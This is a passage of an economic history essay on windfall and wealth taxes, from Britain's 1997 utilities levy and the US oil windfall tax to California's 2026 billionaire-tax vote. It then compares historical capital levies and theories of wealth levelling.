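Between 1984 and the mid-1990s Conservative governments sold the state's telephone, gas, water, electricity and railway companies. They set many of the share prices low to attract buyers, and regulators set price limits that turned out to be generous to the companies. Profits and executives' pay rose quickly. The Labour Party promised a windfall tax and won the election of May 1997 by a wide margin. Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, introduced the tax on 2 July.

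Brown's officials did not ask what each company was worth in 1997. They asked what investors would have paid for it at the time of the sale if they had known how profitable it would be. The calculation took the company's average annual profit after tax over its first four years in private hands, or fewer if it had not been private that long. It multiplied this average by nine, a cautious ratio of share price to profit, and subtracted the actual sale value. The company paid 23 per cent of the difference:

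tax = 0.23 × (9 × average profit − sale value)

A company sold for £1,000 million that then made an average profit of £180 million a year had a notional value of £1,620 million. Its windfall was £620 million and its tax bill about £143 million. If its profits had averaged £110 million, the notional value would have been below the sale price and it would have owed nothing.

Britain's 1997 windfall tax on privatised utilities was to raise £5.2 billion in two instalments, including £2.1 billion from electricity companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan*. The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997) puts the largest bill at £704 million, shared by the two successors of British Gas, which the government had sold eleven years earlier.

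The companies had years of warning but could do little to avoid the tax. The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* applied to any company that was benefiting from a privatisation windfall on budget day, including businesses that had since split off from a privatised company. The sale price was public and the profits were already in audited accounts, so managers could not reduce them afterwards. Moving abroad would not have helped a company whose assets were pipes, reservoirs and a licence to serve one region of Britain.

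The original shareholders bore much less of the tax. Someone who bought water shares cheaply in 1989 and sold them in 1993 kept the whole gain, while a pension fund that bought them at the higher price faced the tax. The economist Chennells identifies this as the tax's main fault in *The windfall tax*, though she considers a one-off tax on past profits efficient if people believe that it will not recur. News of Labour's plans had probably already lowered share prices before 1997, so part of the burden fell on whoever owned the shares when investors began to take the promise seriously. In *They lost the argument, now they must pay the price*, *The Independent* newspaper made a similar complaint about delay, contrasting the tax with a 1981 levy that Geoffrey Howe, then chancellor, imposed on banks while they were still making unusual profits.

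Some of the gain was also not strictly a windfall. To encourage utilities to cut costs, British regulators let them keep the savings until the next price review. The tax formula treated those savings the same as profit from a low sale price. The tax was still popular, partly because Brown spent the money on finding work for unemployed young people.

### Levies that depended on future prices

The American Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax raised much less than projected. Congress passed it in 1980, as President Jimmy Carter was lifting price controls on American oil. Despite its name, it was a tax on each barrel, charged on the difference between the market price and a base price that rose with inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* compares the projected $393 billion with actual receipts of $80 billion by 1988. Companies could deduct the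 tax from their taxable income, which reduced the net yield to about $38 billion, against a projected $175 billion.

Falling prices shrank the expected windfall and caused most of the revenue shortfall, as Tax Notes concluded before the repeal. The average price of American oil fell by 23 per cent, from $33.09 to $25.43 a barrel, between mid-1981 and the end of 1985, according to the IRS's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1985*. If a barrel's base price had risen from $16 to $19 over those years, the taxable gap between sale price and base price would have shrunk from about $17 to $6, or by 62 per cent. Actual annual tax bills fell by 78 per cent. Exemptions also let some gains go untaxed, since about a third of American oil was exempt in 1985. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

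The European Union's "solidarity contribution" of 2022 worked more like the wartime excess profits taxes. Member states had to tax oil, gas, coal and refining companies at 33 per cent or more on the part of their profits above 120 per cent of their 2018–2021 average, or pass an equivalent measure. At 33 per cent, a company that had averaged €100 million in profit and made €300 million in 2022 owed about €59 million. The rules took effect in October 2022, when companies had already earned most of that year's profits. Governments could also apply them to 2023 profits.

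In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the levy for that year alone and expected it to raise about €25 billion. By the middle of 2024 member states had collected €16.5 billion for 2022, and Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis—revenue collected from mandatory solidarity contribution* gives an estimated total of €28.7 billion for 2022 and 2023. The Commission noted in 2025 that some states were still collecting the levy.

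| Tax | Expected yield | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| British utilities tax, 1997 | £5.2 billion | About £5.2 billion |
| US oil tax, 1980–1988, gross | $393 billion | $80 billion |
| EU levy on 2022 profits | About €25 billion | €16.5 billion by June 2024 |
| British Energy Profits Levy, 2022 | £41.6 billion by March 2028 | Just over £11 billion by December 2025 |

The utilities tax met its forecast because the Treasury could calculate each bill from accounts that companies had already filed. Revenue from the other three taxes depended on energy prices that nobody could predict. The forecast for Britain's Energy Profits Levy comes from ICAEW's *banks dodged a windfall tax bullet*, written in late 2022 when gas was still very expensive. A parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2025) gives a later forecast. By December 2025 the Treasury expected the levy to raise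 only another £8.5 billion by March 2031, even though the government had raised the rate and extended the levy by two years.

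## California's vote on taxing billionaires, 2026

The owner of a technology fortune can move to another American state and keep every share, unlike Britain's water companies, which could not leave the regions they served. In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a capital levy on residents worth $1 billion or more, and narrowly passed Proposition 42, which forbids the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets. Both were initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by petition and which can amend the state constitution with a simple majority.

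### The levy

Proposition 40 came from the union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West. Its backers filed it on 22 October 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California One Time Wealth Tax for State Funded Health Care Programs*. It would have taken 5 per cent of a billionaire's net worth, including the first billion. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* shows that the rate was 0.1 percentage points lower for every $2 million a fortune fell short of $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5 per cent, or about $26 million, and someone with $10 billion would have owed $500 million.

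The tax applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, and the assessment date was 31 December 2026. After 1945, several European governments also used past dates to stop owners from reducing their bills. California's residence date fell ten months before the vote but ten weeks after the measure was filed, so anyone who followed the news had time to leave. An earlier draft would also have taxed people who moved out during 2025, with a 25 per cent reduction, but the sponsors dropped that clause in November 2025 (Noonan, Kelly and Chase, 2026). The sponsors kept a rule that added large gifts made after 15 October 2025 back to the giver's taxable wealth.

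Most of the text dealt with valuation. Listed shares counted at their market price, while real estate that the owner held directly, pensions and most retirement accounts did not count at all. For a private company the tax office would have started from a formula:

value of the stake = share owned × (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit)

The formula would have valued a company with a book value of $2 billion and profits of $400 million at $5 billion, so a 20% stake would have counted as $1 billion. Many young technology companies have few assets and no profits, so the formula would have valued them at almost nothing. The measure therefore set a minimum value based on the price investors had paid for shares in the previous two years.

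Another rule presumed that an owner's share of a private company was at least as large as his share of the votes. A founder with 5 per cent of the shares and 40 per cent of the votes in a $40 billion company held a stake worth $2 billion, but the rule would have valued it at $16 billion and taxed him $800 million. He could have submitted an appraisal to contest this, but he would have needed clear and convincing evidence. In *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, written for the Tax Foundation, a research group critical of most wealth taxes, Walczak argued that the real rate could be far above 5 per cent and that founders could lose control of their companies. Founders' special voting shares often do not trade even when the company is listed, so the rule might have applied to some very large companies. The harm would have depended on how readily officials accepted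 appraisals.

Taxpayers could have paid in 2027 or in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5 per cent a year on the unpaid balance. Only very high inflation could have eroded those payments as it eroded the French ones in the 1940s. An owner whose bill exceeded the value of all his publicly traded assets could have deferred payment, then paid 5 per cent of whatever he later took out of his private holdings. The state would have received more if his company grew and little if it failed, much as if it had taken shares in payment. He would still have owed the tax if he left California.

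The sponsors counted about 200 billionaires with $2 trillion between them, so a 5 per cent tax would come to $100 billion. In the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the state's neutral Legislative Analyst expected "tens of billions of dollars" and considered the exact sum very hard to predict. Nine tenths of the money would have gone to healthcare and the rest mainly to education and food assistance. The union wanted the money to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut, a loss it estimated at $100 billion over five years.

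### The campaign and its money

Reports of rich people leaving California began in late 2025. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were among those who started cutting their ties with the state, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). The union put Brin's wealth at nearly $300 billion. If he had succeeded in moving his residence before January, he would have avoided a bill of nearly $15 billion, about a seventh of what the sponsors hoped to collect in total. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he would stay for eight years and arranged with the company to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake.

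Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, opposed the tax from early on and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. In June the union offered to lower the rate to 2 per cent, which by its own estimate would have raised at most $40 billion. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, and the measure went ahead at 5 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders campaigned for the measure. Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the California Teachers Association, which often side with Democrats, opposed it.

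Wealthy opponents also sponsored their own measures. Two of them, Propositions 41 and 42, reached the ballot with wording that conflicted with the tax, and voters rejected Proposition 41. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, Kiernan (2026) adds that the rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures early in the year. The union had little left to answer advertisements claiming the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

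The published totals for the opposition's money differ because they cover different things. Firstenberg (2026), in *The Battle Against Proposition 40*, reports that Building a Better California, a committee set up by Brin and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had raised more than $333 million by 17 October to fight Proposition 40 and support the rival measures. Nearly a third of it came from Brin. Hwang (2026), in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax. Kiernan's "nearly $400 million" describes the same effort, including the rival measures. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for Proposition 42. These sums overlap, so they cannot be added. The opponents spent roughly ten times as much as the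 supporters.

The Associated Press declared on 9 November that Proposition 40 had lost, with 47.2 per cent in favour and 52.8 per cent against. Its voter poll found that most people under 30 voted yis and about seven in ten of those over 65 voted no. Voters from households earning less than $100,000 split about evenly. A shift of 3 points would have changed the result. Campaign spending or Newsom's opposition could have moved that many votes, and their effects can't be separated using one election.

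### The arguments on each side

Supporters argued that billionaires pay too little. The measure's findings cite research by Balkir, Saez, Yagan and Zucman estimating that billionaires pay 24 per cent of their income in total taxes, against 30 per cent for the average taxpayer. Shareholders owe income tax on their gains only when they sell, and the gains can escape the tax entirely if they die first. California's billionaires owned $300 billion in 2011 and over $2 trillion in 2025, and supporters said the levy would take less than they typically gain in a year. Supporters appealed to fairness and the need for money. They did not try to show which gains were windfalls, and the levy would have charged a founder and an heir with equal fortunes the same amount.

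Opponents pointed out that the top 1 per cent of earners pay nearly half of California's personal income tax, so schools and hospitals would lose money every year if those people left. Newsom added that a single payment could not fix a recurring deficit. This is a reasonable objection to funding permanent services with a one-time tax, but a weaker one if the money was meant to cover a few years while the state adjusted to the federal cuts.

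The campaign for Proposition 42 was mainly about savings. In the official arguments in the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, supporters objected to "double taxation", in which people pay tax when they earn money and could pay again for keeping it. They also said that people planning for retirement need rules that do not change afterwards. The union replied, correctly, that Proposition 40 applied only to billionaires. The measure also exempted most retirement accounts. But a tax that starts with the very rich can spread. The American income tax reached few people in 1913 and most workers by 1945. Swiss voters had similar worries about the levy they rejected in 1922. Firefighters' and police unions backed the ban to protect their members' pensions.

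### Do the very rich move?

The Legislative Analyst estimated that departures would probably cost the state less than $1 billion a year in income tax. The Ventura County Taxpayers Association's *Ballot Warning*, which opposed the levy, cites a much higher California Tax Foundation estimate that the proposal had already led nine billionaires to relocate, at a cost of $2.77 billion a year. That is about $308 million each. If all of it were income tax at the state's top rate of 13.3 per cent, each would have to report about $2.3 billion of income every year. Some founders sell shares on that scale in some years, but it seems high as a lasting average.

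If the levy had raised $50 billion, losses at the higher estimate of $2.77 billion a year would have taken 18 years to cancel the gain, ignoring interest, and losses of $1 billion a year would have taken 50. Instead, the state has collected nothing from the levy and has lost the income tax of anyone who moved because of the proposal.

Research on ordinary high earners finds that few move. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, Young, Varner and colleagues (2016) used federal tax records to find that about 2.4 per cent of Americans who earned at least $1 million in a year moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population. Differences in tax had only a small effect. In *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, Rauh and Shyu (2024) studied California's 2012 increase of up to 3 percentage points in its top income tax rates.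 An extra 0.8 per cent of the taxpayers in the new top bracket left the following year. But the state lost about 45 per cent of the expected revenue in the first year and 61 per cent within two, mostly because those who stayed reported less income.

Billionaires seem to respond more. In *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), Moretti and Wilson followed the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans after 2001, when Congress began to phase out a federal credit that had cancelled the cost of state inheritance taxes. The number living in states with such a tax fell by 35 per cent compared with other states, and older people were more likely to move. Moretti and Wilson calculated that most states would still gain from the tax, but that California would not, because it would lose so much income tax when billionaires left.

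European estimates concern annual wealth taxes. In *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (2025), Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano examined Spain after 2011, when Madrid was the only region that did not charge its residents the national wealth tax. The number of wealthy people in Madrid rose by about 10 per cent relative to other regions. In *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024), Jakobsen and colleagues found much smaller effects in Sweden and Denmark, where avoiding the tax meant leaving the country. Raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent in the long run.

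These studies suggest that the rich move more readily when they can stay in the same country, and that the richest are the most mobile. California's billionaires are among the richest, and they can leave the state without leaving the country. But the taxes in these studies were all permanent. A one-off levy with a fixed residence date gives owners a very strong reason to leave before that date and almost none afterwards, unless they expect another levy. In February 2026, Noonan and colleagues guessed that departures might halve the number of billionaires liable to pay. Nine departures out of 200 is far below half, but the share of the wealth that left could be much larger than the share of the people.

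### How firmly Proposition 42 closes the option

Proposition 42 led by 2.6 points with about 96 per cent of the votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The measure adds an article to the state constitution that bars any new state tax on the ownership of personal property, which covers shares, business interests, intellectual property and savings accounts. Existing taxes can continue, as can taxes on land, buildings and income.

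The law now bars the legislature from passing such a tax, even if every member wants it. Before the vote, the legislature could tax shares and bonds, but the constitution capped the rate at 0.4 per cent of their value, so the union needed an amendment to charge 5 per cent. A tax of 0.4 per cent on $2 trillion would have raised about $8 billion a year if nobody had moved or hidden assets. California's Democratic leaders who said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked the details of Proposition 40 have now lost the chance to write an asset tax of their own.

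The article also bans most retroactive taxes, including any tax based on where someone lived before the tax took effect. GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text* reproduces the exceptions, which let the legislature apply a tax retroactively by up to a year if the governor has declared an emergency and the money goes only to dealing with it. A future levy therefore couldn't use a past residence date unless voters removed this ban too. Without such a date, owners could wait for the result of the vote and then leave the state.

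The legal barrier is fairly low, since voters can repeal the article by a simple majority on another ballot measure. It would have failed in 2026 if about one voter in seventy-five had switched sides. The union plans to try again in 2028, but its prospects look worse than the margin suggests. It would have to persuade voters both to remove the ban and to approve the tax, although a single measure could do both. The political scientist Wesley Hussey told the Associated Press that he did not expect such a favourable electorate again soon (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Billionaires who fear a second attempt also have two years to move.

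Proposition 42 is a clear example of entrenchment, because the people with the most to lose from a tax paid for a rule that prevents it. But slightly more than half of the voters chose that rule, many of them to protect their own savings, and voters can reverse it. The attempt to tax billionaires also seems to have prompted the ban. Opponents of wealth taxes said that legislators and interest groups had introduced six wealth tax proposals in recent years, and none of those had led to a constitutional ban.

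### Income taxes on high earners passed

Voters were much more willing to tax large incomes. On the same ballot, Californians permanently extended a higher tax rate on individual incomes above $371,000 to fund education. Washington's voters kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's replaced their single income tax rate with graduated rates that reach 8.4 per cent above $1 million. That year, legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on people with incomes over $1 million.

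One explanation is that people accept a tax on income because they pay one themselves, while a tax on assets sounds like a threat to their savings. But the income taxes faced far less opposition money, and California's only continued rates people were already paying. These differences make it hard to tell how much voters cared whether the state taxed income or assets.

An income tax is a poor substitute for a tax on assets when it comes to the largest fortunes, because a founder can keep his shares and borrow against them for money to live on. The income taxes will mostly fall on surgeons, lawyers, executives and people who sell a business.

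## What decided whether gains were recovered

Governments recovered very different shares of the gains described so far, and some kept what they recovered for decades while others lost it within a few years. The first table gives dates and amounts for fourteen cases. Amounts given as shares of national income are sums of yearly receipts.

| Case | Gain arose | Law passed | Money or land changed hands | How much the state took |
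|---|---|---|---|---|
| American industrial fortunes | From 1870 | 1894 (void in 1895), 1913, heavy rates in 1917 | From 1917 | Over 70 per cent of incomes above $1 million at the peak, 24 per cent in 1925 |
| Germany, emergency levy | 1914–1918 | December 1919 | 1920–1923 | About 15 billion marks of an expected 70 to 90 billion |
| Czechoslovakia, levy | 1914–1918 | April 1920 | 1920s | 50 to 60 per cent of the expected sum |
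| Switzerland, proposed levy | No particular gain | Voters refused, December 1922 | Never | Nothing |
| France, solidarity levy | 1940–1945 | August 1945 | Mostly 1946–1947 | 3.7 per cent of national income |
| Netherlands, two levies | 1940–1945 | September 1946, July 1947 | Mostly 1948 | 22 per cent of national income |
| Japan, farmland | Before the war | October 1946 | Mostly 1948–1949 | 38 per cent of farmland |
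| Japan, capital levy | Before and during the war | November 1946 | From 1947 | A third of payers' property, over 70 per cent for the richest 5,000 households |
| South Korea, farmland | Before 1945 | June 1949 | 1950–1952 | 21 per cent of tenanted land |
| West Germany, equalisation levy | June 1948 | August 1952 | 1949–1979 | 29 per cent of national income |
| Philippines, farmland | Before independence | 1955, 1963 | Hardly at all | Very little |
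| Norway, oil | From 1973 | June 1975 | Every year since | About 52 cents per dollar of sales up to 2014 |
| Britain, utilities | 1984 to mid-1990s | July 1997 | Two instalments | About £5.2 billion |
| California, proposed levy | Mostly since 2011 | Voters refused, November 2026 | Never | Nothing |

The second table lists what helped and hindered each attempt, and how long the result lasted.

| Case | Helped | Hindered | How long it lasted |
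|---|---|---|---|
| American industrial fortunes | War, need for revenue | Supreme Court, early gifts, unsold shares | Cut by 1925, high again from 1936 to 1980 |
| Germany, emergency levy | Quick law | Inflation, thirty-year instalments | Annual wealth tax took over in 1923 |
| Czechoslovakia, levy | Stamped banknotes, frozen deposits | Falling prices, difficult assessment | One-off |
| Switzerland, proposed levy | War debt | Long public debate, money leaving | Never began |
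| France, solidarity levy | Banknote exchange, exchange controls | Inflation | Wealth shares hardly changed |
| Netherlands, two levies | Frozen accounts, pre-war tax records | Gains that officials never found | One-off |
| Japan, farmland | Occupation, tenants on land commissions, inflation | Landlords taking fields back | Large estates did not return |
| Japan, capital levy | Occupation, frozen deposits, exchange controls | Undeclared property | No family regained a whole business group |
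| South Korea, farmland | North Korea's example, farmers' votes | Early private sales, exemptions | Landlords did not recover, but many new owners had parted with their land by 1959 |
| West Germany, equalisation levy | Capital controls, low inflation, expellees' votes | Fixed instalments in a growing economy | Thirty years of payments |
| Philippines, farmland | Guerrilla threat | Landowners in Congress | Stronger law only in 1988 |
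| Norway, oil | Immovable fields, state ownership | Companies' threats to stop investing | Still in force |
| Britain, utilities | Immovable assets, past accounts | First shareholders had sold | One-off |
| California, proposed levy | Federal health cuts | Early notice, opponents' money | Ban on new asset taxes |

### Testing the conditions

Speed by itself explains little about the success of capital levies, although Eichengreen's account gives it great weight. After 1945, France legislated first, followed by Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany, and each collected a larger share of national income than the one before, the opposite of what he would expect. Delay did not cause the higher yields, since France taxed most fortunes lightly and collected during rapid inflation, while West Germany charged 50 per cent. But a late law clearly can succeed. Speed mattered more where owners could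 use the extra time to move or sell their assets. Money left Switzerland during the debate of 1922, and Korean landlords sold about half of their tenanted land before the state could buy it.

Japan, Norway and Britain recovered large gains from land, oilfields and water mains, which owners cannot move. The Philippines also had land but recovered very little, because landowners helped to write the law. Movable wealth can sometimes be recovered too. Czechoslovakia taxed bank deposits fairly successfully because officials had already recorded and frozen them.

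A fixed assessment date worked well for the British utilities tax, which used sale prices and profits that nobody could alter. It was much less effective in France, where taxpayers could not reduce their bills but inflation reduced the bills' real value. Under California's proposal, owners could avoid the tax by moving away before the residence date. Norway needed no such date because it taxes each year's profits.

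Capital controls probably explain why West Germany could wait four years to pass its levy. They did not protect France against inflation, and Britain recovered the utility gains without them.

A government can take wealth from its owners more easily when it does not depend on them. The American occupiers of Japan and the Kuomintang in Taiwan both took property from people whose support they did not need. Such independence is not essential, since West Germany's parliament had to bargain with the country's industrialists and still collected more than neighbouring countries did. Nor does it guarantee action. The Americans in Korea sold formerly Japanese-owned land but left Korean landlords alone. An outside government can also lose interest, as the United States did when it stopped breaking up large Japanese companies.

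The American taxes of 1917 and the European levies of 1945 followed a shared emergency, and Scheve and Stasavage's argument about compensation for wartime sacrifice helps explain their politics. Norway in 1975 and Britain in 1997 recovered gains without a comparable emergency. Britain in 1920 had just been through one, yet the cabinet refused even a levy on war fortunes.

People who gain from redistribution may defend it, as Japan's new landowners and West Germany's expellees seem to have done. The French levy had no such group behind it, yet legislators kept it and added a surcharge. Redistribution can also create opponents among people it leaves out. According to PoliSciData's summary of Albertus and Schouela's (2025) study of Portugal's land reform, reform can hurt its sponsors politically where many eligible people receive nothing.

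West Germany and Norway are the hardest cases for simple theories to explain. Both acted through elected parliaments without a threat of revolution, and West Germany acted slowly. In both countries, owners could not put the asset out of reach while politicians argued, and money kept enough of its value to make the revenue worth collecting. Organised groups or institutions also wanted that revenue every year: the expellees in West Germany, and the treasury and state oil company in Norway. The Philippines lacked this political demand, Switzerland could not keep money from leaving, and Germany's currency was collapsing in 1920.

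This explanation fits the cases partly because it was drawn from them. Seven conditions, each present or absent, make 128 possible combinations, far more than the number of cases. Several conditions also arrived together. Within about a year of Japan's surrender, the country had a foreign government, frozen deposits, new banknotes and rapid inflation, so no comparison can separate their effects.

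The cases are also a biased sample, because each involved at least a serious attempt to tax or redistribute. Many fortunes never prompted a bill or a petition, and leaving them out makes recovery look more common than it is. The cases are not independent either. Legislators in 1945 knew how the levies of the 1920s had failed, and the same world wars affected most of the countries in the tables.

### Does it take a catastrophe?

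The historian Walter Scheidel argues that only four kinds of violent shock have greatly narrowed the gap between rich and poor: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that restructure them, the collapse of states, and lethal epidemics. In an essay excerpted in History News Network's *What Tames Inequality?*, he attributes the levelling during the world wars to a combination of destruction, confiscatory taxes, inflation, state intervention and disrupted trade. He also argues that violence does not always reduce inequality, since most peasant revolts failed and civil wars in developing countries tend to increase it.

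Scheidel accepts that land reform sometimes worked, but in a 2017 essay for *The Atlantic* he writes that property owners often subverted it and that the successful programmes owed much to violence or the threat of it. Japan and South Korea fit this pattern, as does the Philippines, where reform was weak once the guerrillas had lost.

Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, assembles evidence going back to about 1300, most of it from Western Europe. Wealth inequality rose for most of that time and fell substantially in only two periods: the century or so after the Black Death of 1347–52, and the years from 1914 to the mid-1970s. In Toulouse the Gini index of wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from about 0.75 in 1335 to 0.61 in 1398. Labour was scarce after the plague, so wages rose and more people could afford to buy the fields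 that heirs sold after dividing estates and finding they did not need them.

That strongly supports Scheidel, but Alfani also found catastrophes that did not reduce inequality. Plague killed about 35 per cent of northern Italy's population around 1630, and wealth inequality there kept rising. Rich families had by then widely adopted entails, legal arrangements that passed the bulk of an estate undivided to the next generation, so a death no longer broke up the family's property. Merchants also moved money from manufacturing into land, which reduced the demand for workers, so wages did not rise. The entails are an early example of entrenchment, because the families with most to lose adopted them after the Black Death had spread property more widely and before the next great epidemic.

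Most wars before 1914 increased inequality, according to Alfani, because governments paid for them with taxes that fell more heavily on the poor. The exception was the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, during which Germany's Gini index dropped from just below 0.68 to about 0.62. A comparison with north-western Italy, which suffered the plague but little of the fighting, suggests that the war caused most of the decline.

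Norway's oil tax and Britain's utilities tax show that a government can recover a large windfall without a catastrophe. They do not directly refute Scheidel, whose claim concerns the distribution of wealth across a whole society. A state can take most of the profit from its oilfields while private fortunes remain as unequal as before.

### Growth from below

Roberto Iacono, reviewing Scheidel's book, hoped for more research on peaceful levelling (*Book Review*). The Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström offers perhaps the fullest argument for it in *Wealth and History* (2021), using revised figures for France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States. The richest 1 per cent owned 50 to 70 per cent of private wealth around 1910 and 20 to 30 per cent in the 1970s. Since then, their share has stayed at about that level in Europe but risen to almost 40 per cent in the United States.

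In *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* (2025), Waldenström gives most of the credit to ordinary people's savings. He writes that 20 to 30 per cent of households owned their homes in 1900, and 50 to 70 per cent did late in the century. Houses and funded pensions now make up about three quarters of private wealth in Western countries. He traces this to education, better wages, unions, mortgage lending and the spread of democracy.

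The share of wealth owned by the rich can fall a long way without anyone losing money. Suppose the richest 1 per cent own 55 of 100 units of wealth, and total wealth then grows tenfold, roughly as wealth per person has since the early 1900s. If their share falls to 20 per cent, they own 200 units, almost four times as much as before. Everyone else's wealth has grown from 45 units to 800.

But if the rich had kept pace with the total, they would have owned 550. The arithmetic cannot show how much of the 350 shortfall came from taxes, war damage or faster saving by everyone else. Waldenström accepts that high taxes held back some large fortunes but considers their effect secondary. His best evidence is Sweden, where the rich's share of wealth fell in much the same way although the country stayed out of both world wars. He also cites Spain, but its destructive civil war in the 1930s makes it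 a weaker example of peaceful levelling.

Waldenström argues that the wars had little lasting effect on total wealth relative to income, but he allows that Germany and France may be exceptions. Albers and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent's share of German wealth fell from close to 50 per cent in 1895 to 27 per cent in 2018, with almost all of the fall between 1914 and 1952. Home ownership probably mattered more after that. In a 2024 presentation, Charlotte Bartels, one of Albers's two co-authors, credited its growth with limiting the concentration of wealth in the post-war decades. On this reading, levies and destruction lowered the share of the rich, and house purchases helped to keep it from rising again.

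Wealth concentration in Germany looks to have followed much the same long-run path as in other countries, despite Germany's hyperinflation, partition and huge levy. Albers and colleagues suggest that the same wars and depression hit all the advanced economies, and that their governments responded with similar taxes. If so, Sweden is a less independent test than it seems, because it was exposed to some of the same shocks and ideas.

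In the United States, the richest 1 per cent have increased their share of wealth since 1980 even though the economy grew and most households owned homes, which is evidence against relying on growth alone. Waldenström finds that the richest 0.01 per cent have increased their share even in Europe. A windfall that went to a few hundred people could therefore make them much richer while barely changing the share of the top 10 per cent.

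### Concessions under threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich minorities in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. They could not credibly promise to share their wealth later, since they could stop paying once the unrest ended. Extending the vote gave poorer people the power to set taxes themselves.

In an invented example of the model, four fifths of the population earn 50 a year and the rest earn 300, so the average is 100. A tax of 40 per cent, shared out equally, raises a poor person's income to 70. A revolution would destroy half of all income and leave the rest to the poor, who would receive 62.5 each. But the poor can organise a revolution only in some years, and in the other years the rich pay no tax.

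If the poor can revolt in one year out of four, taxing the rich in those years gives them an average of only 55. They do better by revolting while they can, unless the rich give them the vote, which secures them 70 every year. If they can revolt in three years out of four, their average is 65 and they have no reason to revolt, so the rich can keep political power by paying these taxes. The model implies that a strong workers' movement may win benefits but delay democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state but did not become fully democratic until 1919.

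Acemoglu and Robinson support the argument with the history of four countries. In Britain, riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives agreed to full democracy in November 1918, during an economic crisis and large protests. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany led to reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Acemoglu and Robinson reject the view that party rivalry explains the British reform, partly because the Conservatives who passed it lost the next election, but this is weak evidence because politicians often miscalculate.

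The theory fits South Korea fairly well, because landlords accepted compulsory purchase after the Communists in the north had given land away. It fits Germany in 1919 less well. Fear of revolution was strong and parliament quickly passed a levy, but the state collected little of it. Norway's oil companies faced no threat of revolution.

The link from votes to redistribution is also weaker than the theory suggests. British taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, but that period includes the First World War. Scheve and Stasavage found that extending the vote had no reliable effect on top tax rates. In a VoxEU summary of their later work with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu and Robinson report that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national output by about 16 per cent, for example from 20 to about 23 per cent, but that they found no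 robust effect on inequality. Their paper *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* also gives some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratisation where a few people own most of the land.

### Power without formal rules

One reason for these mixed results may be that people who lose control of the law keep other kinds of power. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), distinguish de jure power, which comes from constitutions and electoral rules, from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation, bribery or force. Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slaveholders lost their slaves and freed men gained the vote, but planters blocked the distribution of land to former slaves. After the last Northern troops left in 1877, literacy tests and poll taxes kept most Black people from voting. The South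 remained a poor, low-wage farming economy, and its output per person was still about half the national level in the 1940s. World Policy Conference's *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South* concludes that new laws needed the organised power of the state, including soldiers, to enforce them.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, landowners and workers compete over a rule that lowers wages. Each landowner spends money on influence until another dollar would add only a dollar to his expected profit. Suppose democracy gives the workers an advantage worth 10 units of power, and $1 million buys the landowners 2 units. The landowners then spend $5 million more than they did before democracy, and their chance of keeping the rule stays the same.

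Acemoglu and Robinson call this exact result special because it depends on the landowners already spending money under the old system and on the workers being too numerous to organise a response. The broader prediction is more plausible: owners will spend more when they have more to lose and when money buys more influence. To defeat the California levy, billionaires spent less than 0.4 per cent of what its sponsors hoped it would raise.

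Replacing an elite may not be enough to recover the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson use the sociologist Robert Michels's phrase "iron law of oligarchy" for cases in which newcomers inherit the old rules and profit from them. This partly resembles what happened in South Korea, where the landlords lost their political base and businessmen with connections to the ruling party bought former Japanese factories cheaply.

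### Do the rich get the policies they want?

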